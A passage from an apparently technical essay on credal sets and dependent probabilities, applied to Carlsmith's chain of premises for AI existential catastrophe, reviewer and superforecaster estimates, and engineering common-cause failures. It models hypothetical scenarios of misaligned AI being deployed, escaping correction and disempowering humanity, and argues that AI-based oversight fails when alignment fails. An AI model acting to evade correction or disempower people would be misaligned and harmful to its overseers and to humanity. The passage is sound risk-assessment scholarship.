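The tightest link is between steps known to have exactly the same probability. Couso and colleagues call this repetition independence. The two experiments are stochastically independent, the same unknown distribution applies to both, and the joint set is

$$K = \mathrm{CH}\{P \times P : P \in K_1\}.$$

Their example has two urns like the first one, each with five red balls, two white and three of unknown colour, and the assessor knows that both contain the same number of reds. If each urn gives red with probability $p$, drawing white from the first and red from the second has probability $(1-p)p$, which is 0.25, 0.24, 0.21 or 0.16 for five, six, seven or eight reds per urn. If the assessor didn't know that the numbers matched, the interval would be 0.1 to 0.4. Drawing two reds has probability $p^2$, which is between 0.25 and 0.64. Multiplying the endpoints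 again gives the same interval.

Step probabilities move together when an experiment with unknown chances is repeated, which is the usual situation in statistics. This happens in a risk chain that includes two copies of one component, such as two identical pressure switches that fail independently. Multiplying the intervals gives the correct range for the probability that both switches fail, but too wide a range for the probability that the first fails and the second works.

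Repetition independence is also a case where filling in a marginal set with averages changes the answer. Couso and colleagues consider a ticket that pays 3 for red then white, 1 for two reds and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is

$$3p(1-p) + p^2 = 3p - 2p^2.$$

Among the four possible compositions, the highest value is 1.12, with seven or eight reds. Allowing every probability between 0.5 and 0.8 raises the maximum to 1.125, at $p = 0.75$, which none of the four compositions gives. Someone who thinks seven and eight reds are equally likely should average the two joint distributions, which still gives 1.12, rather than use 0.75 for both draws. So when steps are linked, the assessor has to multiply the step probabilities before averaging.

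### Why models usually allow every combination

Most work on larger models ignores links between probabilities. A credal network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with credal sets where an ordinary network has single probabilities. If $B$ depends on $A$, the network needs a range for $A$, a range for $B$ if $A$ happens, and a range for $B$ if it doesn't. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) contrasts two ways to combine these ranges. One takes every combination of endpoints, which gives eight extreme points. The other lists complete sets of values, so a modeller could include only two of the eight.

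They favour the first approach because the largest set adds no constraint that the modeller didn't state, and they report that every credal network in the literature used it. Listing complete sets of conditional probabilities can also allow probabilities that the modeller meant to exclude. In one of their examples, the modeller starts from two such lists, which depend on an earlier variable $Z$, and two opinions about $Z$. The modeller wants to allow only conditional probabilities that mix the two lists in the same proportion for every value of $Z$. However, one average of the resulting joint distributions mixes them in the proportion 4 to 9 for one value of $Z$ and equally for the other. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* also assumes separate specification, partly because linked sets cause problems for conditional independence.

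These are good reasons for a network with dozens of variables, but they are weaker for a chain of six steps, where the assessor can write down the admissible combinations, multiply out each one and take the lowest and highest results. Choosing the largest set is cautious, but it doesn't accurately represent the assessor's beliefs if they know that some of its members are wrong.

### Experts who disagree

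Credal sets often summarise a group's opinions, and the combinations of step probabilities in such a set depend on how the numbers are collected. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Asked for odds, they gave answers from 20/80 to 80/20, or a probability of 0.2 to 0.8, as Mauá and Cozman (2020) recount in *Thirty years of credal networks*. But an attack depended largely on a decision to invade, and two analysts who gave the same odds of an attack could have disagreed about both how likely that decision was and what would follow it.

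In a two-step chain, one expert gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and a second gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.18 and 0.21, so a summary that keeps each expert's whole chain has a range of 0.18 to 0.21. A summary that records only the range for each step has 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.7, which multiply to 0.06 to 0.63. The lower end multiplies the second expert's 0.3 by the first expert's 0.2, and the upper end multiplies the first expert's 0.9 by the second expert's 0.7, but neither expert holds either pair of probabilities.

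There is still a case for working step by step. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose that a group merging its members' probabilities settle the probabilities of the basic events first and let those constrain the rest. They warn that agreement on a compound event can be "spurious", because the members may not agree on any of the events that make it up. The two experts end up near 0.2 while disagreeing sharply about each step, so it would be odd to treat their agreement as strong evidence that the answer is near 0.2.

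Dietrich and List defend the approach partly on the grounds that a person's belief about a basic event may influence their other beliefs without being influenced by them. If so, the other beliefs add nothing to what the group should think about that event. This is doubtful for linked steps, because the first expert may give the second step only 0.2 for the same reason that they give the first step 0.9. Dietrich and List do let the group take correlations into account when it works out the probability of a conjunction, including correlations drawn from the members' own opinions. That doesn't help if both experts think the steps are independent, because each reports a correlation of zero and the link appears only when their step probabilities are compared. Averaging those probabilities gives 0.6 and 0.45, and multiplying the averages gives 0.27, which is higher than either expert's figure for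 both steps together.

If the first expert knows more about step one and the second knows more about step two, the best-informed chain combines the first expert's probability for step one with the second's for step two, which gives 0.63. A summary that keeps only each expert's whole chain leaves this estimate out. But if each expert bases both probabilities on a single set of assumptions about how events will unfold, the recombined chain mixes probabilities that rest on different assumptions.

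A worse problem arises when experts interpret the steps differently. An expert who counts only enormous accidents as step one will give it a low probability and step two a high one, because an enormous accident is more likely to lead to catastrophe. An expert who also counts ordinary accidents will give step one a higher probability and step two a lower one. Combining one expert's step one with the other's step two multiplies the probability of one event by a probability conditional on a different event, so the product isn't the probability of any event.

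Asking the experts is a direct way to find out whether the recombined chains belong in the set. The first expert could imagine changing their estimate for step one to 0.3 and say whether they would still give 0.2 for step two. The second could imagine moving to 0.9 for step one and say whether they would keep 0.7 for step two. If both would keep their step-two estimates, the recombined chains are opinions that real people could hold, and they belong in the set. If not, the experts' answers supply better combinations to replace them. In any case, two chains are a weak basis for a range as narrow as 0.18 to 0.21, since a third expert's estimate could easily fall outside it.

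### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his premises. Nine gave a number for all six premises. The table's figures are percentages. The numbered columns are the premises, and the product is the reviewer's six numbers multiplied together. The last column is the reviewer's own overall probability, which didn't have to equal the product.

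| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
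| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |

The whole-chain probabilities range from 0.00002% to 43.5%. Multiplying the lowest numbers from each column together, and then the highest, gives a wider range of 0.000001% to 54.3%. Both ranges start so low mainly because of David Thorstad's very low figures for premises 3 and 5. Without his estimates, the whole-chain probabilities range from 0.4% to 43.5%, and multiplying the column lows and highs gives 0.02% to 54.3%.

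The upper bound barely moves because Daniel Kokotajlo is at or near the maximum for every premise except the first, so the chain of highest values is close to his own. No reviewer holds anything close to the chain of lowest values, because Leopold Aschenbrenner has the lowest number for premise 1, Ben Garfinkel for premise 3 (once Thorstad is excluded) and the anonymous reviewer for premise 4. Multiplying the lowest values together gives a figure about twenty times lower than any of the remaining eight reviewers reached.

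Two of the reviewers, Christian Tarsney and the anonymous reviewer, come close to the example with two experts. They arrive at 3.5% and 2.3%, but multiplying the ranges between their estimates at each step gives 0.5% to 16.6%. The anonymous reviewer put premise 4 at only 10%, expecting early warnings and feedback to prevent high-impact failures, and premise 5 at 90%. Those numbers make sense together, since a failure that got past the feedback would suggest that the feedback wasn't working. The 90% no longer has that explanation when it is paired with Tarsney's 40% for premise 4.

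Premise 6 looks like a better candidate for recombination. Carlsmith considers whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe to be substantially a question of ethics, so someone could accept one reviewer's forecast up to that point and another's values. Keeping each reviewer's first five numbers together and letting the sixth vary from 50% to 98% gives a range of 0.3% to 43.5%, again without Thorstad. This method can also include the philosopher David Wallace, who answered the first five premises and left the sixth blank. Even here, forecasts and values aren't fully separate, because Aschenbrenner's 50% rests partly on a prediction that uncorrected systems would have only subtly wrong values, which is a claim about AI as much as about ethics.

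### The superforecasters' missing chain

In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Their final aggregated numbers, from May 2023, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%:

$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.58 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.002.$$

Multiplying the forecasters' six aggregated probabilities gives 0.2%, but their aggregated probability for all six premises together was 1%. Carlsmith pointed out this difference when he wrote about the results on 18 October 2023. Each aggregated number is the median answer to one question, and different people can give the median answers to different questions, so there may be no forecaster who gave all six.

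Multiplying the median probabilities for each step can mislead. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. The median for each step is 0.5, so the product of the medians is 0.25, but the median of the three products is 0.09. If the first forecaster had instead given 0.9 to both steps, the second 0.5 to both, and the third 0.1 to both, the two methods would have agreed at 0.25.

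In the superforecasters' first answers, which they gave separately in September 2022, the product of the six medians (0.9%) was higher than the median overall probability (0.3%), the reverse of their final answers. Among the twenty who gave all six numbers, the median of the individual products was about 0.14%. The highest individual product was 16%, whereas the highest answers to the six questions multiply to 64%. High numbers were spread over more people here than among Carlsmith's reviewers, so combining the separate ranges for each step inflates the upper bound much more.

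Some of the difference also comes from individual forecasters whose overall probability doesn't match the product of their own steps. One gave an overall probability of 5%, although the six step probabilities multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15% against a product of 0.4%. Kokotajlo's gap is smaller, at 65% against 43.5%. Keeping the whole chain doesn't settle which number to keep in these cases, so someone building a credal set from these forecasters' answers would have to ask them whether they stand by the steps or the total.

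## How a shared driver makes the product wrong

Five of Carlsmith's nine reviewers gave 65% or more to premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build. Those five gave premise 5, permanent disempowerment, between 50% and 95%, while the other four gave premise 5 between 0.5% and 50%. Both answers probably reflect how hard each reviewer thinks alignment is, that is, building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. The difficulty of alignment is a shared driver, an uncertain condition that changes the probability of several steps at once.

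Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and an assessor gives "hard" a probability $h$ somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. A catastrophe needs two steps:

- Step $A$ is that developers deploy misaligned systems. It has probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy.
- Step $B$ is that people fail to correct the problem afterwards. It has probability 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy.

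Once the difficulty is known, the steps are independent. The unconditional probability of each step is then an average over the two cases:

$$P(A) = 0.8h + 0.1(1-h) = 0.1 + 0.7h, \qquad P(B) = 0.1 + 0.6h.$$

The step intervals are 0.31 to 0.52 for $A$ and 0.28 to 0.46 for $B$, and multiplying them gives 0.087 to 0.239. But both steps happen with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ if alignment is hard and 0.01 if it is easy, so

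$$P(A \cap B) = 0.56h + 0.01(1-h) = 0.01 + 0.55h,$$

which runs from 0.175 to 0.34. The product's lower end is half what it should be, and its upper end misses everything above 0.239.

The product goes wrong because a deployment of misaligned systems is evidence that alignment is hard. By Bayes' rule, an assessor who started with $h = 0.3$ should move to $0.24/0.31$, or 0.77, after learning that $A$ occurred, and one who started with 0.6 should move to 0.92. The range for $B$ rises from 0.28–0.46 to 0.565–0.654.

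Multiplying the interval for $A$ by this conditional interval for $B$ gives $0.31 \times 0.565 = 0.175$ and $0.52 \times 0.654 = 0.34$, the correct lower and upper bounds. The assessor doesn't need to mention difficulty, provided they suppose $A$ when they think about $B$. That may be hard, because the conditional range doesn't overlap the unconditional one, and someone who starts from the unconditional range and adjusts upwards will probably stop too soon.

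### Weight on the driver's states

Multiplying unconditional intervals is sometimes valid even with a shared driver, as varying the assessor's opinion about $h$ shows.

| Probability that alignment is hard | Step $A$ | Step $B$ | Product | True interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.010 to 0.560 | 0.010 to 0.560 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.16 to 0.64 | 0.027 to 0.467 | 0.065 to 0.505 |
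| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.087 to 0.239 | 0.175 to 0.340 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.180 | 0.285 |

The driver has the same effect on the steps in every row. In the top row the product is exact, and in the bottom row, where the assessor's opinion is perfectly precise, it is too low by more than a third. What changes is how much weight the distributions at the ends of the set put on each state of the driver. The error for a given $h$ follows the rule for mixtures from the discussion of strong independence:

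$$P(A \cap B) - P(A)\,P(B) = h(1-h)(0.8-0.1)(0.7-0.1) = 0.42\,h(1-h).$$

This is zero when $h$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $h$ is 0.5. If $h$ can take any value from 0 to 1, the set's two extreme distributions put all their weight on hard or all on easy, and the steps are independent under both. If $h$ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, every distribution in the set puts some weight on each, so the steps are dependent under all of them.

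An assessor might list a driver's states as possibilities without saying how likely each one is. The driver then only links the step probabilities, which can make the product interval too wide but never makes it leave out an admissible value. If the steps are independent in each state, the chain's probability in each state lies inside the product interval, and so does any average over states. If the assessor instead puts some minimum weight on more than one state, the product interval can leave out admissible values. The step intervals shrink because each end is now an average over states, but the chain's probability is an average of products, which is not the same as the product of those averages.

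The top row describes a strange state of mind, though. With $h$ free to be anything, the range for $B$ is 0.1 to 0.7 both before and after the assessor learns of $A$. Step $A$ is epistemically irrelevant to $B$ because, whatever happens, the set still contains distributions that give a probability near 1 to alignment being easy. Most people who watched developers deploy misaligned systems would think alignment was harder than they had supposed. Anyone who would react like that already puts weight on both states, and shouldn't multiply the unconditional ranges.

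More steps make the error worse. If $h$ stays at 0.5 and we add a third step with the same probabilities as $A$, the product of the three unconditional probabilities is 0.081, while the true probability is 0.2245. The product is now too low by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for two steps.

### When visible difficulty prompts caution

Difficulty could also make a later step less likely. If alignment is obviously hard, governments and developers may watch deployed systems closely and be ready to switch them off, whereas if it looks easy they may not bother. Suppose $B$ has probability 0.2 if alignment is hard and 0.6 if it is easy, and leave everything else alone. Then

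$$P(B) = 0.6 - 0.4h, \qquad P(A \cap B) = 0.16h + 0.06(1-h) = 0.06 + 0.1h.$$

With $h$ between 0.3 and 0.6, the interval for $B$ is 0.36 to 0.48. The product of the unconditional intervals is 0.112 to 0.250, but the true interval is 0.09 to 0.12. This time the product is too high, and its upper end is more than double the true one.

Conditional assessment no longer corrects the product completely. Given $A$, the probability of $B$ is 0.290 when $h = 0.3$ and 0.231 when $h = 0.6$. Multiplying the ends of the conditional intervals gives 0.072 to 0.151. This interval contains the true one, so it isn't wrong, but it is nearly three times as wide. The step probabilities are linked again, since $A$ becomes more likely and $B$ given $A$ becomes less likely as $h$ rises. Only a model that includes the driver removes the extra width.

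When $h$ is 0.5, the two versions of the example have identical step probabilities, 0.45 for $A$ and 0.40 for $B$. The chance that both steps happen is 0.285 if difficulty makes correction fail more often and 0.11 if it prompts caution. The product, 0.18, is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so a reader who has only the step probabilities can't tell which way it errs.

### A bound that needs only the direction

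If the driver shifts the probability of every step in the same direction, the chain's probability is at least the product of its unconditional step probabilities. An assessor who knows the direction of these effects but not their strength can therefore use the product as a lower bound.

To prove this for two steps, order the driver's states so that neither step becomes less likely as we move up the order. Let $f(D)$ and $g(D)$ be the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ when the driver is in state $D$, and suppose the steps are independent given $D$. Now draw two states, $D$ and $D'$, separately from the assessor's distribution over states. Whichever of them is higher, $f$ and $g$ are both at least as large there, so

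$$\bigl(f(D) - f(D')\bigr)\bigl(g(D) - g(D')\bigr) \ge 0.$$

Multiply this out and take the average over all possible draws, writing $E$ for the average. The two matching terms each average to $E[fg]$ and the two crossed terms each average to $E[f]\,E[g]$, which leaves

$$2E[fg] - 2E[f]\,E[g] \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(A \cap B) \ge P(A)\,P(B).$$

The same argument works for a third step with $fg$ in place of $f$, because the product of two probabilities that never fall also never falls. Repeating the argument covers a chain of any length.

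The result holds for every distribution in the credal set, whatever weight it puts on the driver's states. If the step intervals run from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the chain therefore has probability at least $l_1 l_2 \cdots l_n$. The Fréchet upper bound still applies at the other end, so

$$l_1 l_2 \cdots l_n \;\le\; P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) \;\le\; \min(u_1, \dots, u_n).$$

In the original example, where difficulty raises both probabilities, this gives an interval of 0.087 to 0.46. Unlike the product interval, it contains the true interval of 0.175 to 0.34.

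These are the bounds given earlier for steps that never make a later step less likely, and a driver of this kind is one reason to believe the steps meet that condition. Ferson and colleagues credit Williamson with suggesting that an analyst who knows only the sign of a dependence should use that sign. Their example is a group of components with similar manufacturing and repair histories, which could plausibly be positively dependent but not negatively. They also cover negative dependence between two events, where the product becomes the upper bound and the lower bound is still the Fréchet bound. For the version in which difficulty prompts caution, the range is 0 to 0.250.

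We can't narrow the positive-dependence interval from either end without more information about the driver. If the driver has no effect, the steps are independent, which gives the lower end. Reaching the upper end requires a driver that determines practically everything, as the random point's position does in the earlier construction with nested stretches.

With two drivers, the inequality still holds if they are independent of each other and each pushes every step the same way, because we can apply the argument to one driver at a time. But suppose shorter timelines raise only the probability of step $A$, greater alignment difficulty raises only the probability of step $B$, and the assessor thinks alignment will be easier if powerful systems arrive soon. Then $A$ is evidence against $B$, even though each driver raises the probability of its own step.

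### Common causes in engineering

Engineers met this problem when they started to rely on redundancy. A reactor with two backup pumps looks very safe if you assume the pumps fail independently, but a flood or a bad batch of parts can disable both. Ferson and colleagues list vibration, contamination, humidity and fire among the possible causes of these "common-cause failures" and, citing a 1981 handbook on fault trees, say that in practice they can often dominate random hardware failures. If one cause can disable every component that must fail for an accident to happen, the accident is at least as likely as that cause disabling them all.

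People can be the common cause too. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes an operator who calibrates three sets of comparators in a reactor's protection system, one after another. An operator who gets the first wrong may well repeat the mistake on the other two. On one measure of reliability importance, this was the human error that mattered most to the probability of a core melt.

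The Reactor Safety Study, an early assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants, used the bounds above for such cases. Its analysts usually took the geometric mean of the two bounds as a best estimate. A review of the study called this choice arbitrary. Samanta and Mitra explain that the geometric mean also increasingly underestimates joint failure as the individual failures become rarer, because the independence bound lowers the mean.

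Their comparison model, the beta factor, shows how far. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, $\beta$, comes from a cause that disables all of them. Estimates for six types of component clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. For two components that each fail with probability $p$, the chance that both fail is then roughly $\beta p$ when $p$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Failure probability of each component | Independence | Geometric mean | Beta factor |
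|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 32 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 320 in 10 billion | 10,000 in 10 billion |

Some critics doubt that a single ratio like the beta factor can describe every kind of failure. Even so, the bottom row gives a strong reason not to multiply. Chained AI estimates usually have much larger step probabilities than these, so their errors are factors of two or three rather than ten thousand. If an assessor splits a risk into many small probabilities, the error grows towards the engineers' figures.

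Software engineers call one such driver difficulty. Some safety systems run two programs, written by separate teams, and work as long as either program responds correctly. In experiments, the programs tended to fail together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, trace the standard explanation to Eckhardt and Lee, who pointed out in 1985 that some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too, by the same reasoning that led from $A$ to $B$ in the alignment example.

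In 1989 Littlewood and Miller found that joint failure can also be rarer than the product. This can happen when the teams are required to use different methods, because the inputs that are hard for one program may then be easy for the other. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that anyone could be certain of having achieved this for a particular pair of programs.

They were also wary of a shortcut they had heard from engineers licensing a real protection system, which had to fail at most once in a million demands. The engineers claimed failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the two channels. They considered these figures very pessimistic and hoped the pessimism would make up for any dependence when they multiplied. The objection is that this uses caution about the failure probabilities to offset optimism about independence, without checking that the caution is large enough. A risk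 assessor who rounds every step up "to be safe" and then multiplies is doing the same thing. With $h = 0.5$ in the alignment example, the assessor would have to round 0.45 up to 0.57 and 0.40 up to 0.50 just to reach the right answer.

Littlewood and Povyakalo propose asking for an explicit doubt instead. If $a$ and $b$ are the two failure probabilities, and $d$ is the assessor's probability that the dependence is worse than independence, the chance of joint failure is at most

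$$(1-d)\,ab + d\,\min(a,b).$$

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, a 10% doubt that they fail independently raises the upper bound on the probability of system failure from one in a million to about 100 in a million per demand. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound falls to about 21 in a million. An assessor of AI catastrophe risk can't lower the bound this way, because nobody can run 2,000 trials of a catastrophe.

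Other engineers have used sets of distributions to model common-cause failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) uses a set of prior distributions, taken from a model by Walley, for the fractions of failures that involve one component, two components and so on. This gives each fraction a lower and an upper expectation. The analyst has to choose a separate parameter that controls how quickly the set responds to data, and values between 1 and 10 seemed reasonable. Earthquakes are a shared driver that plant design cannot remove. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) concentrate on the equipment for which the treatment of dependence in an earthquake makes an important difference to a plant's calculated risk.

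### Two valves and one unknown failure rate

A shared driver can also be entirely a gap in the analyst's knowledge. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains a case that Apostolakis and Kaplan described in 1981. Two identical valves sit in parallel, and the system fails if neither opens. Nothing physical connects them. But the engineers estimate both failure probabilities from the same data, so if they have underestimated one, they have underestimated the other. Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

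Let $X$ be the unknown failure probability that the valves share. For any given value of $X$ both fail with probability $X^2$, so the engineers' overall probability is

$$E(X^2) = E(X)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X),$$

where the variance, $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, measures how spread out their opinion about $X$ is. Multiplying the two means leaves it out. With Apostolakis and Kaplan's data, the mean is 0.0015 and its square is about 2.3 in a million, whereas $E(X^2)$ is 6 in a million. The product is too low by a factor of 2.7.

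In the earlier example of two pressure switches with one unknown failure rate, multiplying their intervals gave the correct range for the probability that both fail. This worked because a bare range allows the rate to be exactly at its bottom or exactly at its top. A distribution spreads its weight between those ends, and an engineer who reduces it to its mean before multiplying discards that spread, which affects the probability that both fail.

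A simulation can easily correct this error by drawing one failure rate on each run and using it for both valves. Drouin and colleagues warn that common-cause failures still need a separate allowance, since a fire could disable both valves even if analysts knew their failure rate exactly. They also point out that the error can go unnoticed, because analysts usually drop combinations of failures whose calculated frequency is below some cut-off. A combination that looks negligible only because someone multiplied the means may therefore be removed from the model before anyone checks it.

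The same arithmetic applies to averaging opinions about AI. Suppose someone thinks each of Carlsmith's nine reviewers is equally likely to have the correct numbers. The right figure for that person is 11.2%, which comes from multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities together and then averaging the nine products. Averaging the nine answers to each premise first and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, half the right figure. Most of the 11.2% comes from two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

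### Which way difficulty and timelines push

For AI, the evidence about direction is mostly arguments. The clearest recent one concerns alignment and oversight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) list four ways humanity might survive powerful AI: science hits a barrier, people ban the research, the systems are aligned, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%.

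Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that 50% is the wrong number for oversight. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, and that only works if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. He splits oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each half of the original 50%. If alignment has failed, the methods that depend on it are useless, so oversight now succeeds only 25% of the time and

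$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 \approx 9.4\%.$$

That is 50% more than 6.25%, although Grossi puts the increase at roughly a third. His correction is a reminder that a person can write the condition down and then forget to use it. It doesn't dispute the chain rule, since Cappelen and colleagues had already defined each probability as conditional on the earlier failures. The even split between methods is arbitrary, as he more or less admits, and giving AI-based oversight no chance seems too harsh, because a weaker system that does what its developers want could still catch a stronger one that doesn't. But he seems right to raise the estimate, since whatever makes alignment fail is likely to make oversight fail too.

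Hard alignment could instead lower the probability that anyone deploys dangerous systems, but only if the difficulty shows early. Grossi discusses the possibility that a warning shot, an early accident that alarms people, leads to a ban on further research. Early warnings were also the reason Carlsmith's anonymous reviewer gave premise 4 a low figure. An assessor who uses "difficulty" as the driver may therefore need to separate difficulty that shows early from difficulty that stays hidden before they can say whether it raises or lowers the probability of deployment.

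Carlsmith's chain deals with much of this by making the difficulty of alignment a separate step, which premises 4 to 6 then assume. Doing the same in the two-step example means multiplying $h$, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives 0.168 to 0.336. This is slightly below the true 0.175 to 0.34 only because it leaves out catastrophes that happen even though alignment is easy. The method works less well if "hard" covers everything from awkward to hopeless. The reviewers all assumed premise 3 when they answered premise 5, and still disagreed enormously.

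The direction of the effect is harder to determine for timelines, meaning how soon powerful systems arrive. Early arrival makes the first premise of a chain with a deadline more likely, almost by definition. It also leaves less time for safety research, which should make both deployment of misaligned systems and failure to correct them more likely. But Carlsmith notes that timelines also affect how much evidence present-day systems provide about future risks. If dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble the ones researchers can already study, so lessons from today's failures are more likely to carry over.

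Delay can also create risks. In one of Grossi's scenarios, a warning shot leads people to attempt a ban and research funding disappears, but powerful AI still arrives, only later and largely through improving itself. By then, the methods for controlling it are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where he thinks accidents may have held back the development of safer reactors. This is only a scenario, but it gives an assessor a reason not to assume that longer timelines make every later step safer.

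The positive-dependence bounds therefore seem reasonable for alignment and AI-based oversight, where a common difficulty would raise both failure probabilities. They are not safe for a chain in which timelines or visible warnings are the main shared drivers. Bounds from conditional steps remain valid there, though they may be too wide.

An assessor who has only unconditional probabilities and can't tell whether the dependence is positive or negative could use Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound. With 0.45 for $A$, 0.40 for $B$ and an even chance that the dependence is positive, the probability of both is at most $0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.29$. If the two versions of the example are the only candidates and are equally likely, that probability is about 0.20.

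## Building a joint credal set around a shared driver

An assessor who can describe the driver itself can put it into the model. The usual tool is a credal network, the diagram of arrows and local credal sets described earlier. For a driver $D$ and two steps, the driver is the root and an arrow runs from it to each step:

$$A \leftarrow D \rightarrow B.$$

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it. Each variable needs a credal set for every combination of its parents' values. $D$ has no parents, so it needs only one, here a range for the probability that alignment is hard. $A$ and $B$ each need one range for the case where alignment is hard and another for the case where it is easy.

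Mauá and Cozman draw the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia as a network in which a shared driver, a Soviet decision to invade, has arrows to a military build-up, to propaganda and to an attack. Once an analyst knows whether the Soviets have decided to invade, the build-up gives no further information about the attack. An analyst who doesn't know would raise the probability of an attack on seeing the build-up, because it is evidence of the decision.

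Missing arrows also matter, because each variable is assumed to be independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, given its parents. There is no arrow between $A$ and $B$ above, so the steps are independent once the difficulty is known. With credal sets, "independent" needs a definition here too, and the two common definitions produce different joint sets.

The strong extension applies strong independence to the whole network. It is the convex hull of all products of the form

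$$P(d,a,b) = P(d)\,P(a \mid d)\,P(b \mid d),$$

where each factor comes from its local set. Mauá and Cozman prove that each combination of local extreme points gives an extreme point of this set, and that lower and upper probabilities occur at such combinations.

Under epistemic irrelevance, the corresponding joint set is the epistemic extension, which De Bock calls the irrelevant natural extension of the network. It is the largest joint set in which, once a variable's parents are known, learning about other variables that aren't downstream of it never changes its range. In the graph above, neither step is downstream of the other, so the condition applies in both directions and the steps are epistemically independent within each state of the driver. An assessor who wants irrelevance only from $A$ to $B$ has to draw an arrow from $A$ to $B$ and give $B$ the same range whether or not $A$ happened.

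If every step has arrows from the driver and from all earlier steps, the two extensions coincide. By the chain rule, any joint distribution is a product of each step's probability conditional on the driver and all earlier steps, so no independence assumption remains to be interpreted. The choice of independence concept matters only where the assessor has left out an arrow.

### The construction

1. Name the driver's states. They have to exclude one another and cover every case, and their definitions should be clear enough that someone could later say which state had held.
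2. Give a range for the probability of each state.
3. For each step, give a range in each state, supposing that the earlier steps have happened.
4. Write down any combinations of these probabilities that can be ruled out.
5. Compute the bounds.

With three or more states, the ranges in the second item have to fit together. If three states have lower ends of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the upper end for the first can't be above 0.4, because the other two always add up to at least 0.6.

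The ranges can come from data or from experts. *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) describes a network for assessing debris flows, a kind of landslide, that combines both with physical formulas. For data, it gives a rule of Walley's under which the probability of an event that happened $k$ times in $N$ trials ranges from $k/(N+s)$ to $(k+s)/(N+s)$, where $s$ controls how cautious the estimate is. With three occurrences in ten trials and $s = 2$, the range is 0.25 to 0.42. Most steps in an AI risk chain have no such trials, so the assessor has to supply the ranges directly.

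If nothing is ruled out in the fourth item, the bounds for the whole chain have a simple formula. Let $l_{i,d}$ be the lower end of step $i$'s range in state $d$, and let $w_d$ be the probability of that state. Then

$$\underline{P}(\text{all}) = \min_{w} \sum_d w_d \, l_{1,d}\, l_{2,d} \cdots l_{n,d},$$

where the minimum is over the admissible probabilities for the states. The upper bound uses the upper ends and a maximum. This is marginal extension again: multiply within each state, then average over the states in the least favourable way.

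The minimum comes from giving as much weight as possible to the states where the chain is least likely. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* has an example with four states, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. An event has lower probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 in them. The first two states get 0.3 each and the other two get 0.2 each, so the event's overall lower probability is 0.52.

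### Hard and easy alignment with intervals

The earlier example with hard and easy alignment gave each step an exact probability in each state. Suppose the assessor can give only ranges:

| | Alignment hard | Alignment easy |
|---|---|---|
| Step $A$, developers deploy misaligned systems | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Step $B$, people fail to correct the problem | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

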